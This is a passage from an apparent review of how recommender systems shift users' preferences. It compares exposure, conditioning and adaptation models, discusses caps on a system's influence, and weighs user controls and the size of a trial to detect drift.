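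Facebook's demotion of borderline videos is the only remedy tested on real users among these studies, but the test measured exposure and engagement, not preferences. People saw fewer of these videos because Facebook demoted them, and that doesn't establish that people had become less interested in them. Facebook also didn't test slower updates, because changing the parameters of a working system was impractical.

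*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for balancing clicks against harmful content when recommendations also affect what users want. In simulations that started from real film data, its policies did better than the alternatives on both clicks and harm. The method needs a definition of harm, which is difficult to give when the change is that a user comes to like neon images more.

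### Three effects that call for different remedies

Curmei and colleagues argue that models of changing preferences should start from effects that psychologists have measured. They build separate models of three:

- In mere exposure, people come to like what they see often. Each image moves the taste a fixed share of the way towards itself, even if the user dislikes it.
- In operant conditioning, people react to surprise. An image that is better than expected attracts the taste, and one that is worse than expected repels it.
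- In hedonic adaptation, the taste gradually returns to a baseline, whatever the app shows.

Experiments suggest that repeated exposure can substantially raise or lower how much people like an image. In one, each additional exposure to a picture of an unfamiliar product raised ratings of its proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, people's happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points out of 100 over three viewings of 15 seconds each. A trial to detect preference drift should therefore test for falls in liking as well as rises.

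The right remedy depends on which effect is strongest. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, an app can push a user's taste away from a disliked image by showing it, whereas under mere exposure, showing that image would pull the user's taste towards it. Showing random images would gradually weaken every strong preference under mere exposure, but under pure adaptation the choice of images would make no lasting difference.

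The models also make different predictions that a platform could check. In simulations, mere exposure kept ratings fairly steady even as the content changed, while conditioning made them rise and fall in cycles. Curmei and colleagues found no sign of such cycles in the psychological literature and say the conditioning model may need revising. They haven't tested any of the three models on data from a real recommender.

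Their simulations also show that a recommender can score well on common measures by steering users' tastes. They designed one that shows only items in the direction in which the user's taste seems to have just moved, which pushes it further that way. This recommender does worse than a standard method for users with fixed tastes, but it achieves higher ratings and more varied consumption when users come to like what they are shown (mere exposure). The diversity requirements that make some regret guarantees possible therefore don't ensure that an app won't change users' tastes.

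### Setting a limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose capping how far a user's expected preferences under the system can differ from those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The designer limits this distance at each moment and in total over time.

This formula can miss large changes because it averages the preferences before measuring the distance. Rossi and colleagues' simulated reader ended up at +0.60 or −0.30, and at +0.15 with a random feed. If the first two outcomes are equally likely, their average is also +0.15, so the measured influence is zero even though the site always moves the reader 0.45 away from the random-feed baseline. Measuring the distance for each outcome before averaging would give 0.45.

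The limit at each moment is also meant to control how fast preferences change, but it only restricts how far they are from the baseline, so a system could move them the full allowed distance in one step. Limiting speed would require comparing preferences at each step with those at the step before.

### Giving users more control

Some remedies would be controls that users can see. Participants in the SwipeGANSpace study asked for several, but Nakashima and colleagues didn't test any of them, and no one appears to have tested whether they limit drift.

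One participant wanted a "neither" option, which would give the system information that comparisons can't provide. If someone answers "neither" to more and more randomly chosen images while liking more of the bandit's choices, their taste may be narrowing. The designer would have to decide how the bandit should treat the answer, because counting it as a reward of 0 would penalise the direction the bandit had just tried, even if the previous image was equally bad.

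Another participant wanted the preferred image to stay for the next comparison. This would prevent the error in the earlier lawyer example, where a worse face won because the user compared it with a rejected one. But if a face stayed for many rounds, the user would see it and choose it repeatedly, and each could make them more attached to an early choice. Nakashima and colleagues kept the existing comparison because they wanted only one image on a phone screen.

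They suggest a heat map of the changed areas for the participant who wanted to know how each new face differed from the last. The closest evidence that this might limit drift comes from the product experiment that Curmei and colleagues review. When the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, each exposure raised ratings by 0.03 points instead of 0.2. A heat map might not have the same effect, because it draws attention to the differences between faces rather than to their unfamiliarity.

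A fourth participant said it would be less stressful to know whether the system was narrowing the image roughly or working on details. Nakashima and colleagues suggest displaying the balance between exploration and exploitation, and perhaps letting users adjust it. Part of this would be easy with UCB. When it picks a direction that doesn't have the highest average reward, it must have done so because of the uncertainty bonus, so the app could label the image "trying something different". Users could then treat the image as a test instead of a judgment about their taste.

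An app could save the bandit's counts and the user's comparisons after each swipe and let the user restore them. No participant asked for an undo button in the published comments, though some liked how the system returned to an earlier image after trying something very different. Undo would help after an accidental swipe or a forced choice between two bad images, but it wouldn't restore an earlier taste. Someone who had come to like neon would swipe right on it again, and the profile would return to its state before the undo.

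Users can also limit drift without special controls. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* models people who sometimes ignore recommendations, or use the platform less, to keep their opinions from moving too far. But they would have to notice the drift first, and someone who enjoys the new images may have no reason to look for it.

The trial could test these controls by giving some people in the bandit group an extra button or label. If the bandit alone changes ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation and a control halves that change, detecting the reduction would take about 1,000 people with the control and 1,000 without it.
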